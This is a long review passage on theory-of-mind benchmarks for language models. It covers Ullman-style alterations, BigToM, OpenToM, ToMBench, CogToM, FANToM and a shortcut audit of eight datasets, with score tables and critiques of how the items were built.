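Hu and colleagues explain their distinction between giving the same answers as people and computing them in the same way. Suppose that people use a procedure f to get from someone's actions to a judgement M about that person's mental state, and that a model uses a procedure f′ to get from the same information to its own judgement M′. Those who credit models with theory of mind have usually shown that M′ matches M, while those who deny it have tried to show that f′ differs from f, and both can be right.

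The claim that a model uses the same procedure as people is stronger than the claim that it gives the same answers, because the same procedure will produce the same answers. The claim that this shared procedure resembles a theory is stronger still. It means that the procedure contains an account of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and uses that account to infer beliefs and desires from actions.

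Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would also pass, but this wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

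This explains much of the disagreement, but altered items still compare answers, just on more unusual inputs, so they do not directly reveal the procedure behind an answer. If a model and a person agree on the original stories but disagree on the altered ones, their procedures differ somewhere. The difference may be in how they reason about beliefs, or in something else the story requires, such as knowing that people can see through clear plastic.

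Hu and colleagues warn that as models improve, researchers have to write more contrived items to make them fail, and that these items demand more of other abilities, such as keeping track of more people or reasoning about physical objects. They recommend that researchers list these extra demands and add control questions for each. They also warn that companies may train later models on published items, which would raise the scores without changing how the models reason, so they recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed.

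### Which step GPT-4 missed

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the warning by rewording 14 stories about a mislabelled transparent container to spell out one step of the reasoning at a time. If GPT-4 failed because it missed a certain step, supplying that step should raise its score. They collected 20 answers per story for each wording.

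| Wording | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 90% |

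Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. The score rose to 90% only when the story stated that the character recognised the contents. The two wordings just above the last are controls, which show that most of the gain did not come from the extra sentence or from the mention of a mental process. GPT-3.5 improved less, from 22% to 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

An overview of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the failures to language models never having seen a transparent bag. The table gives this explanation only limited support. If GPT-4 had failed only because it lacked experience of clear plastic, the clause saying that anyone could see inside should have helped.

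GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at something will know what it is. This was at least partly a failure of theory of mind, which includes working out what someone knows from what they can see. Percepts and knowledge are two of the seven categories in the ATOMS classification. Pi and colleagues call the inference common sense, which would make it one of the extra demands that Hu and colleagues warned about, but that warning applies less strongly to this item because the inference is also part of theory of mind.

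The wording that worked also nearly gives away the answer, because a reader who knows that the character has recognised the ice cream has little left to infer about what she believes. The 90% result shows that GPT-4 could use this fact when the story supplied it, and that it wasn't just repeating the label.

### Reasoning models and newly written alterations

Since late 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, one for each alteration, because the models might have seen the originals in training.

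The models solved most of the altered items. On the ten questions covering five of the alterations, Claude scored 100% with its reasoning switched on and 70% with it off. The other three models scored between 85% and 90%. Answers earned half credit if they were nearly right, or if the model changed its mind when asked to explain itself. With reasoning off, Claude at first said that a man who had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself would believe it contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why.

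De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach some of the time. The difference between the two settings of Claude fits this conclusion, but one story per alteration is a very small sample.

No model fully solved the remaining two alterations, in which the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them. GPT-5 got half marks with the transparent containers, and all the other scores were zero. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene.

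A simpler explanation is that the stories are ambiguous. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back, enters the room, and "doesn't know what happened" while he was away. The question is where he will look for the flower. The answer scored as correct is the suitcase, since he would see the flower there at once. Ullman's version of this alteration says that the character looks around the room, but this one does not. A reader could reasonably answer that Adu will look on the chest first, and de Haan and colleagues did not check how people answer these stories.

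Even so, other evidence suggests that reasoning models are too quick to see false beliefs. In its summary of the flower story, Claude called it a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues also reprint scores from a 2025 study that used a reworded version of ToMi. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. For o3-mini at its highest effort setting, the figures were 99.5% and 28.5%. By contrast, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones.

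Scores of 28.5% and 36% are worse than guessing between two containers, so these models often treated a character as mistaken when the character was not. They would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark made up only of false-belief stories. DeepSeek R1 did better, scoring 77% and 59.5%.

### GPT-5 and the curse of knowledge

Most of these studies treat the correct answer as the one people would give, but people have systematic biases. One is the curse of knowledge, in which people who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that somebody else will look there. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested models for this bias in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

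The experiment adapts a 2007 study by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. Alice puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in a row, and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four. The model has to estimate the probability that Alice will look first in each container. In one condition, the story leaves out where the violin went. In another, the violin is in the red container, which now stands where the blue one was. In the third, it is in the purple container, which stands elsewhere. Alice's belief is the same in all three, so any difference in answers between conditions must come from what the respondent knows.

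| | Chance given to the blue container |
|---|---|
| People (2007) | 59–71% |
| GPT-5 | About 100% in every condition |
| GPT-4o | 43% when the new location was unknown, about 77% when it was known |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–35% |

Knowing the violin's location raised people's estimate for that container by 11 percentage points, with a further effect when Alice might plausibly look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias. GPT-4o did better when it knew the location, which is the reverse of the human pattern. When it did not know, it often answered where the violin might be instead of where Alice would look.

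GPT-5 was more often correct than people were, but it failed to match their answers. A benchmark that scores only correctness would miss this failure, which matters when someone wants a model to predict what people will actually think. Yongsatianchot also asked the models to guess how the average person would respond. GPT-5's estimate was that people would give the blue container 80–85%, which allowed for some error but less than people actually made.

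### An audit of eight datasets

Ullman altered stories and tested whether the model's answers changed to match. Another method is to leave the stories unchanged and look for a simple rule that gets the answers right without reasoning about minds. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this for eight benchmarks in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. While training a model on Hi-ToM, they had noticed that it did better on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), even though its written reasoning made no sense.

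The audit had two parts. In the first, a language model read a small sample of questions with their answers and proposed rules, such as naming the last container mentioned. The researchers turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. They counted the rule as a shortcut if

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.20,

where A(h) is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the score from guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference also had to be statistically significant.

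In the second part, Zhong and colleagues looked for cues in the wording, such as the length of an option or the number of words it shares with the story. They calculated how much each cue reveals about whether an option is correct, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and flagged a dataset if the average was 0.15 or more.

ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed. OpenToM, ToMATO and the video benchmarks MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed. The table gives the main rules for the datasets that failed.

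| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Say where the object was when the outermost character (the first one named in the question) left | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
| ExploreToM | For questions about rooms, name the only or most prominent room. For questions about containers, name the last one mentioned | 87%, or 91% with an extra rule for questions about the beginning |
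| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container. If it contains "beginning", name the first | 75% overall |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if the short excerpt supplied with the question contains their name. On questions of fact, reject any option saying that the text does not provide the information | 86% on the questions covered |

The Hi-ToM rule is the most damaging because it ignores everyone in the question except the first person named, so a model could use it without working through nested beliefs. In simple stories without lies, the answer depends on who left first, so the rule works whenever that person is also named first. Its accuracy suggests that the questions usually name that person first.

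The rule's 75% score on ToMi does not show that the belief questions have a shortcut. Both parts of the rule apply to the reality and memory questions, which are poor controls anyway. If half the questions were controls, a program that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 75%.

ExploreToM's result is more surprising, because ExploreToM searched for stories that strong models fail. Evidently a language model can fail on stories that follow a pattern simple enough for a program of a few lines to use.

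A shortcut in a dataset doesn't necessarily inflate models' scores. On the four flagged datasets, the rules beat GPT-4o by more than ten percentage points, so GPT-4o can't have been relying on them consistently. Zhong and colleagues accept that the datasets may still be usable for testing. They worry mainly about training, because a model rewarded for correct answers will find the easiest way to produce them.

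To measure this, they trained two small models on ExploreToM and tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They tried three training methods: training directly on the correct answers, reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without it. The ranges cover all three methods.

| Model | ExploreToM before | ExploreToM after | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
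| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 49.5% | 93.2–96.4% | 38.5% | 31.3–32.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 94.3–96.1% | 43.6% | 34.0–35.3% |

Both models became nearly perfect on the dataset they had trained on and got worse on the other. The logical consistency of their reasoning, as graded by two stronger models, fell from an average of 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10 after reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

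Hi-ToM is an awkward choice for the second test because it failed the audit, so a rise in scores could simply have meant that the models had found its shortcut. The drop does show that what the models learned from ExploreToM did not carry over. This result conflicts with Sclar, Yu and colleagues' finding that their Llama model improved on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM. The two teams used different models and training procedures, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

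Training on OpenToM, which had passed the audit, worked better, at least with one method. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the larger model's score from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO. When the model learned only the correct answers to the same questions, it scored 63.5% on ExploreToM and 56.8% on ToMATO.

A pass means that the search found no sufficiently good rule, which is weaker than saying that none exists. On a test with four equally common answers, a rule that scored 44% would pass, because it beats guessing by only 19 points. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, and they acknowledge that some may remain. (ToMATO's builders also ran their own check for cues in individual words.)

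In another experiment, they trained models on OpenToM and on ToMATO, then changed a detail in each test story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. The accuracy of models trained only on the correct answers fell from 83% to 66% on OpenToM and from 88% to 74% on ToMATO. With reinforcement learning and written reasoning, the drops were smaller, from 89% to 81% and from 90% to 85%. Some of the loss came from rewritten stories whose answers were debatable. The rest suggests that even on the datasets that passed, the models had partly learned cues that did not depend on the changed detail.

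Zhong and colleagues found that questions that only require tracking events, including many belief questions, are the most prone to shortcuts. Questions about intentions were less prone to them. None of the four datasets that passed goes beyond second-order questions, and the researchers could find no dataset of third- or fourth-order questions without serious shortcuts.

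## Stories covering more mental states: BigToM, OpenToM and ToMBench

In a story about a moved object, a reader only has to work out who saw the move. Starting in 2023, researchers built benchmarks from stories in which characters want things and act for reasons, so they could ask what a character feels or will do as well as what the character believes.

### BigToM: one causal template, 200 stories

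In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) started from a simple account of how minds work. What people perceive determines what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together determine what they do. The researchers turned this account into a template with a slot for each part, and GPT-4 wrote one sentence per slot. The template also has an event that changes the situation, which the character either notices or misses. One of GPT-4's stories is about a barista called Noor:

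| Slot | Sentence, condensed |
|---|---|
| Context | Noor is a barista in a busy coffee shop |
| Desire | She wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk for a customer |
| Percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk |
| Belief | She believes that the pitcher contains oat milk |
| Event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk while she is busy |
| Percept of the event | True-belief version: she sees the swap. False-belief version: she does not |

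The model has to answer whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. The correct answer is almond milk if she sees the swap and oat milk if she does not. A model that overlooked the swap would also answer "oat milk", so Gandhi and colleagues credit a correct answer to the false-belief version only if the model also gets the true-belief version right.

The question about Noor is a forward question, which involves inferring what she believes from what she perceives. Other forward questions go one step further and involve predicting what the character will do. For example, Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster, and an octopus then opens it and reveals that it is empty. Mei will look for another oyster if she notices this, and will otherwise dive for the one she spotted.

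Backward questions start from the action. The story leaves out whether Mei noticed the octopus, but says that she dived for the oyster, and the model has to infer that she still expects a pearl. By Bayes' rule,

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief),

where P(belief) depends on how likely she was to notice the octopus. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she noticed, and that she would dive 95% of the time if she expected a pearl and 10% of the time if she thought the oyster was empty. Then the probability that she expects a pearl is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. If she would dive for an empty oyster 40% of the time, perhaps for the shell, it falls to about 70%. Backward questions therefore have less certain answers than forward ones, and people get them wrong more often.

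Some of the backward items are also badly worded. In one, the wind blows a package containing a book off Azola's doorstep, and a neighbour leaves a different package there with a scarf inside. Azola retrieves the original package. The gold answer is that she believes "the package" contains a scarf, but a reader could easily take "the package" to mean the one she retrieved.

For the control conditions, Gandhi and colleagues replace the event with an irrelevant one, such as a school of fish swimming past Mei. She should still expect a pearl, whether or not she notices the fish. They also vary whether the story states the character's initial belief. Combining three kinds of question with true or false beliefs, relevant or irrelevant events, and stated or unstated initial beliefs gives 24 conditions, and a 25th asks only for the initial belief. With 200 filled templates, this makes 5,000 items.

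The gold answers follow from the template, as long as GPT-4's sentences make sense. Two of the researchers checked half of the templates and rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average for how well they tested the intended behaviour. In a separate study, 200 online participants rated a sample of BigToM items as clearer than crowd-sourced items and at least as good as items written by experts. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors.

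These checks may have missed a fault. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on nine benchmarks, used part of BigToM but removed 50 items because their stories left out the event that the gold answer depended on. The 50 items appear to be one from each of 50 templates, so the fault probably lies in how one condition was put together rather than in GPT-4's writing.

These are GPT-4's first scores, with the initial belief stated and no worked example. Guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time.

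| Question | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, to a belief | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Forward, to an action | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Backward, to a belief | 62% | 77% | 40% |

Twenty people scored 82% and 72% on the two versions of the backward questions. GPT-4 scored higher than they did on the false-belief version, but in that version the story states the correct answer as the character's initial belief, so a model can succeed by repeating it. One worked example in which the character was mistaken raised GPT-4's backward false-belief score to 92% and lowered its true-belief score to 57%. The example may have biased the model toward treating characters as mistaken.

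GPT-4 both wrote the stories and took the test, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that a model can write each causal step correctly and still fail to infer a missing one. They also had Claude 2 write a second set of stories. On these, GPT-4 scored about the same as it had on its own stories, and higher than Claude 2 did.

BigToM covers more situations than ToMi, but nearly the same mental states. Each story states what the character wants, and none of the 25 conditions uses the question GPT-4 wrote about that desire. The forward stories also state whether the character noticed the event, so a model rarely has to work out what someone could perceive. Gandhi and colleagues did this on purpose, because they don't count failing to realise that people can see through clear plastic as a failure of theory of mind. They report that GPT-4 solved the transparent-container stories when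 given a sentence saying that the character could see through the container. Pi and colleagues found that a similar sentence made no difference.

### OpenToM: movers with motives

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, kept ToMi's moved objects but gave the person who moves them a reason. Each story has a mover, who moves an object, and an observer, who may or may not see it happen. The mover has one of three personalities:

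| Personality | What the mover does |
|---|---|
| Considerate | Tries to make the observer comfortable |
| Inconsiderate | Suits herself |
| Negativistic | Tries to make the observer uncomfortable, by getting rid of something she thinks the observer likes or showing off something she thinks the observer hates |

To create a story for OpenToM, a program picks one character's personality, what each character likes, and what each thinks the other likes, though this guess may be wrong. GPT-3.5 then proposes three intentions with matching actions, picks the one that best suits the personality, and writes the story. The benchmark has 596 stories of about 200 words, plus 100 longer ones written by GPT-4.

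In one story, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. Amy is considerate, so she moves a rubber duck from a bucket to her backpack to spare him the sight of it. Sam sees her do it, but she doesn't know he saw.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| From Sam's perspective, is the duck still where it started? | No |
| From Sam's perspective, where exactly is it? | In Amy's backpack |
| From Sam's perspective, how has its accessibility changed? | It is less accessible, since people shouldn't take things from Amy's backpack |
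| What would Sam's attitude be to Amy's action, assuming he observed it? | Negative |

The last question is the new one. Amy means well, but Sam only sees her taking something he loves. A model that judges by her personality or intention, which the story tells the reader but not Sam, will wrongly answer that his attitude is positive. For this reason, Xu and colleagues made some movers mistaken about the observer's tastes, so that kind movers sometimes annoy observers and unkind movers sometimes please them. However, the question includes the words "assuming he observed it", so the model does not have to work out whether Sam saw anything. It can answer by comparing how Sam feels about the object with what happened to the object.

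Graduate students supplied the gold answers about attitudes, accessibility and whether the object was still in its original location. A program derived the rest from these answers and the plot. The researchers also looked for words that gave answers away, such as "gratitude" or "upset", and revised 17.8% of the drafts.

To check the answers, three annotators independently answered five questions about each of 100 stories. Xu and colleagues measured their agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low for anyone who always chooses the most common answer. Agreement was 0.99 on locations, 0.86 on attitudes, and 0.77 on second-order questions about accessibility and how full a container is. The paper also reports these figures as human performance, but they measure how well the annotators agreed with each other, which is not quite the same as how often they gave the gold answer.

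| F1 score | Random guessing | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in its first place? (first-order) | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Still in its first place? (second-order) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Attitude | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 Turbo much better at judging whether the object was still in its original place, but hardly helped it with attitudes. It lowered the model's scores on questions about the object's exact location, from 0.51 to 0.45 for first-order questions and from 0.27 to 0.19 for second-order ones. Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, on OpenToM, and it scored 0.98 on the first row of the table but only 0.55 on attitudes.

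Xu and colleagues attribute the errors about attitudes to the mover's personality. Whenever GPT-4 Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, the mover was inconsiderate or negativistic. When it mistook a neutral attitude for a negative one, the mover had one of these personalities about 80% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence, because these are two of the three possible personalities, so about two thirds of such errors would fit the explanation by chance.

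Only one of OpenToM's 23 questions per story is about an attitude, so a model's overall score mostly reflects how well it tracks objects, even though the benchmark is known as a test of feelings. Attitudes can only be positive, neutral or negative, and each is a reaction to a single act. The stories also state characters' intentions and tastes, but none of the questions are about them.

### ToMBench: eight tasks from psychology

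*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapts eight existing psychological tests. The last column of the table shows the scores of the students who provided the human baseline.

| Task | What a question might require | Questions | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome | Explaining why someone who has just won a piano competition feels guilty | 300 | 89.3% |
| Scalar implicature | Working out how many of 18 footballers are goalkeepers if "almost a third" are | 200 | 75.5% |
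| Persuasion story | Choosing the best way to talk a friend into going to the park | 100 | 70.0% |
| False belief | Predicting what someone expects a friend to find in a backpack | 600 | 86.8% |
| Ambiguous story | Inferring what an onlooker makes of two people's body language | 200 | 95.0% |
| Hinting | Recognising what someone who drops a hint wants | 103 | 97.1% |
| Strange stories | Explaining why someone says something untrue, such as a joke or a white lie | 407 | 89.2% |
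| Faux pas | Spotting that someone has said something tactless | 560 | 80.4% |

ToMBench also sorts its questions by ability, using the ATOMS classification. The researchers left out percepts, which they thought required pictures, and some mixed abilities, leaving 31 of the 39 abilities in six of the seven categories. The eight tasks covered only 19 of these, so the researchers wrote 390 more questions for the other 12, bringing the total to 2,860. Beliefs still have the most questions (882), and desires have the fewest (180).

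Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote all of ToMBench from scratch because models already know the classic tests. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of a Sally-Anne test, both models produced something very close to the original. They wrote the new stories in Chinese, based on everyday situations that people had described on social media. GPT-4 then translated the stories into English without seeing the answers, and the researchers checked the translations by hand.

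The same researchers provided the gold answers. One researcher answered the questions another had written, the two discussed any disagreements, and a third joined in if they could not settle them. They agreed on 99.4% of the answers after discussion, so this figure does not show how often people would agree independently.

Twenty graduate students, all native speakers of Chinese, together completed the Chinese version to provide a human baseline. They averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks, compared with 75.3% for the best model, a version of GPT-4. GPT-4 beat the students on false beliefs, the most formulaic task. The students scored 70% on persuasion, which suggests that some of the answers marked correct are matters of opinion, because several arguments might work on the same friend. They did not take the English version, but Chen, Wu and colleagues use the students' scores as the baseline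 for both languages, citing evidence that language and culture make little difference to adults' results on such tasks.

When credit required answering every question about a story correctly, the students' score fell by 13.6 points, and the gap between them and the best model widened from 10.1 to 16.2 points.

GPT-4 did worst on questions about pretending. In one, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station with no plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends down, which, according to the story, looks like flowers in the wind and people smelling flowers. The question is what Tinklo might be imitating. It can't be a sunflower or a person smelling a rose, because Tinklo doesn't know about flowers, so the best of the four options is a robot bending to pick something up. The students got 93.3% of such questions right, while two versions of GPT-4 scored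 26.7% and 3.3% on the English ones. The lower score is far worse than guessing, so something must have led that version to the wrong options, perhaps remarks like the one about flowers.

A multiple-choice score also gives little information about how a model reached its answer, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey. The goalkeeper question, for example, is supposed to test what someone can infer from another person's words, but a model could get it wrong because of the arithmetic.

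### CogToM: 46 tasks

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 46 tasks with 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, and restored the category of percepts. Most of the tasks come from psychology, and four are new. One of these four, inspired by the fable of the blind men and the elephant, tests whether a model understands that relying on a single sense can mislead people.

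The researchers wrote a few examples of each task, and GPT-5.1 expanded 44 of the tasks to between 75 and 150 scenes each. Team members reviewed the results, and 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI then answered the questions, two working independently on each. If the students' answers differed from GPT-5.1's, another reviewer consulted them and revised or discarded the question. GPT-5.1 was also one of the 22 models tested, so this filter may have helped it by removing questions it got wrong. The advantage can't have been very large, because Qwen3-235B, from another company, scored about as well.

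GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max both scored above 80%, compared with 45–55% for the Llama 2 models of 2023. On task types already used in earlier benchmarks, the average accuracy of all 22 models was 90–100% on a large share of the questions, but the new task types were harder.

The models did worst on percepts, with a median score of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the annotators agreed with each other on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a task about whether someone who has not looked can know something, but 96% on one about hidden emotions, which children master later. Tong and colleagues conclude that models acquire these abilities in a different order from children because they learn from text rather than perceiving the world.

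Two details weaken this conclusion. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, which is a serious handicap in working out what a room looks like from someone else's seat. GPT-5.1 also could not write usable items for one of the tasks about other people's viewpoints, so the researchers had a program generate them by swapping the nouns in five examples. The items therefore repeat the same five layouts, and a model that fails those will fail every copy.

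Tong and colleagues acknowledge that written versions of visual tests lose something and that all of their scenes are static. They compare the models with the rate at which two annotators agreed, instead of with a human score. This rate again measures consistency rather than accuracy.

### Scores from late 2026

Chung and colleagues tested 12 models on parts of all four benchmarks. The table shows four of the models. Jev is a "typed decision model", which returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text.

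| Accuracy on a subset | Options | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Jev-1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 2 | 86.9% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| OpenToM | 2 or 3 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| ToMBench, English | 2 or 4 | 75.1% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| CogToM, English | 4 | 78.1% | 81.5% | 77.7% | 81.3% |

These are small or inexpensive models, and Luna ran at a low effort setting, so the table does not show the best that current models can do. The scores are also not comparable with the original ones. The same version of GPT-3.5 scored about 59% on the full English ToMBench in 2024. It is older than ToMBench, so it cannot have learned the answers, but the subset may be easier.

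OpenToM is the hardest of the four for all of these models. BigToM has only two answer options per question, which makes it look easier than CogToM. Adjusted for guessing, so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score, Luna scored 70% on BigToM and 75% on CogToM.

### Second-order questions and changes over time

According to a comparison table in *ToMATO* (2025), BigToM has no second-order questions, and those in OpenToM and ToMBench are only about beliefs. The original papers support this. All of OpenToM's attitude questions are first-order, so none of them is about how Amy thinks Sam feels about the missing duck. In ToMBench, the only ability with "second-order" in its name is in the belief category.

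Some of ToMBench's other questions, including those about white lies and sarcasm, also require a reader to consider what one person thinks about another's mind. Someone who tells a white lie wants to spare another person's feelings, and a sarcastic speaker expects the listener to know that the remark is untrue. ToMBench doesn't count these questions as second-order, so its scores can't show whether this kind of reasoning makes them harder for models.

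The paper on DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change, says that BigToM and ToMBench ask only about isolated moments. This is true of BigToM. Noor's belief changes when she sees the swap, but each question is about her belief either before or after it, and none asks whether or why it changed. It is also largely true of ToMBench, although its definitions of "mixed emotions" and "multiple desires" include people who feel or want different things in succession, so a question about them could cover more than one moment. CogToM goes slightly further, with a task that involves revising a second-order false belief.

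## Conversations that people leave and rejoin: FANToM

Most of the benchmarks described so far consist of stories. A writer skips what seems obvious and keeps what matters to the plot, so the text is not a fair sample of what happened. Researchers call this reporting bias. In a story about a mistaken character, the reason for the mistake matters, so the narrator tends to state who saw what, as in the story of Carlos and the apple.

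Kim and colleagues built FANToM from conversations because speakers seldom say who has missed a piece of information. People chatting about a dog, for example, don't remark that one of them was out of the room when its breed came up. A reader has to work out who knows the breed from who was there at the time.

FANToM's conversations make it fairly plain that a character has missed something, though a model still has to infer what. Characters announce that they are leaving and say "I'm back" when they return, because the prompts that produced the conversations required it. In one published example, Cory says, "now that Hazel is gone, we can talk about the psychology of retirement."

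### From small talk to question sets

Kim and colleagues got poor results when they told language models to write theory-of-mind questions about a conversation directly, so they split the work into steps. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote the conversations, and GPT-4 wrote the material for the questions.

1. The generator picks a topic, such as pets, and shuffles its subtopics (breed, special moves, favourite food). Two or three characters who have just met at a social event discuss the first one.
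2. For each later subtopic, it chooses characters at random to leave or join, with up to five present at once. Anyone who leaves gets one of 64 reasons, such as an expiring parking meter, and the others carry on talking.
3. When a character comes back, the prompt tells the model not to mention details from the earlier conversation.
4. GPT-4 compares the conversation before and after the return, and summarises what came up only before it.
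5. From this summary, GPT-4 writes three fact questions and answers each one twice. The full answer uses the part that the character missed. The limited answer uses only the part that the character took part in.
6. GPT-4 turns each fact question into a question about what somebody believes, and turns the two answers into two possible beliefs.

In the paper's main example, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is out, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey returns, and nobody mentions the breed again. The fact question is what breed the dog is. The full answer is a golden retriever, and the limited answer is that there is no information about the breed. This one fact yields six types of theory-of-mind question:

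| Type | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She does not know the breed |
| Belief, choice | The same question with two options: she does not know, or she believes it is a golden retriever | She does not know the breed |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David and Sally |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? (repeated for each character) | Yes |
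| Information access, list | The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David and Sally |
| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? (repeated for each character) | Yes |

The answerability questions take one more step than the information-access questions, because the model has to find the breed in the conversation before working out who heard it. A program scores each free-form answer by measuring whether its meaning is closer to the correct answer or to the wrong one. Kim and colleagues made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the correct ones do, so that a model that only matches words will choose badly.

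Some of the belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes. As in the Sally-Anne story, a model can ignore David and still answer correctly by working out what Kailey believes, because David knows that Kailey was away. This may be why GPT-4 did slightly better on second-order belief questions (66.7%) than on first-order ones (63.8%).

Kailey has no belief about the dog's breed, whereas Sally has a false belief about her marble. Other sets do attribute a false belief to the absent character, but these attributions can be less certain. In one set, Gina misses Anna's explanation that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to be fit. After Gina returns, Anna says that upbeat songs get her going. The gold answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with music. That is a reasonable guess, but Gina might have no belief about how Anna got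 through the workouts.

FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions, including 703 fact questions. It is in English, though *XToM* (2025) includes a translated version. Models get either the full conversation (about 25 turns) or a short version with only the part around a character's absence and return (about 14 turns). The scores below are for the short version unless stated otherwise.

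Three online workers checked each conversation. Ten conversations each received one vote for being incoherent, and the researchers revised all ten. The workers also checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, after which the researchers removed about 8.6% of the question sets.

### The strict score

All the questions in a set depend on who knows one fact. A person who understands that Kailey missed the talk about the dog should get all of them right, however they are worded. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory theory of mind" when a model answers some of these questions correctly but misses others that need the same reasoning.

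To expose such cases, FANToM reports a strict score that gives credit only if a model answers every question about a fact correctly. The usual version leaves out the free-answer question, because the people who provided the human baseline did not answer it. For Linda's dog, a model still has to get at least 11 answers right: one choice, two lists and eight yes-or-no answers.

The table shows the main results from 2023. Flan-T5-XL is a small model that Kim and colleagues trained on part of FANToM and tested on conversations about other topics.

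| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | Flan-T5-XL, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, choice | 93.8% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 93.4% |
| Answerability, list | 90.6% | 37.8% | 51.1% | 78.7% |
| Information access, list | 90.6% | 36.4% | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| Strict score | 87.5% | 12.3% | 26.6% | 53.7% |

Other models of the time scored close to zero on the strict measure. InstructGPT got 17.7% of the multiple-choice belief questions right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually answered as if the absent character knew what they had missed. GPT-4's strict score fell to 4.5% when it was given the full conversation. The strict score of nominally the same version of GPT-4 also fell from 12.3% in June 2023 to 4.1% in October, which supports Hu and colleagues' advice to test models whose weights are public and fixed.

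Kim and colleagues argue that a model must be able to list who knows the breed to really understand what Kailey believes. GPT-4 scored much lower on list questions than on belief questions, which suggests that some of its right answers about beliefs didn't reflect real understanding.

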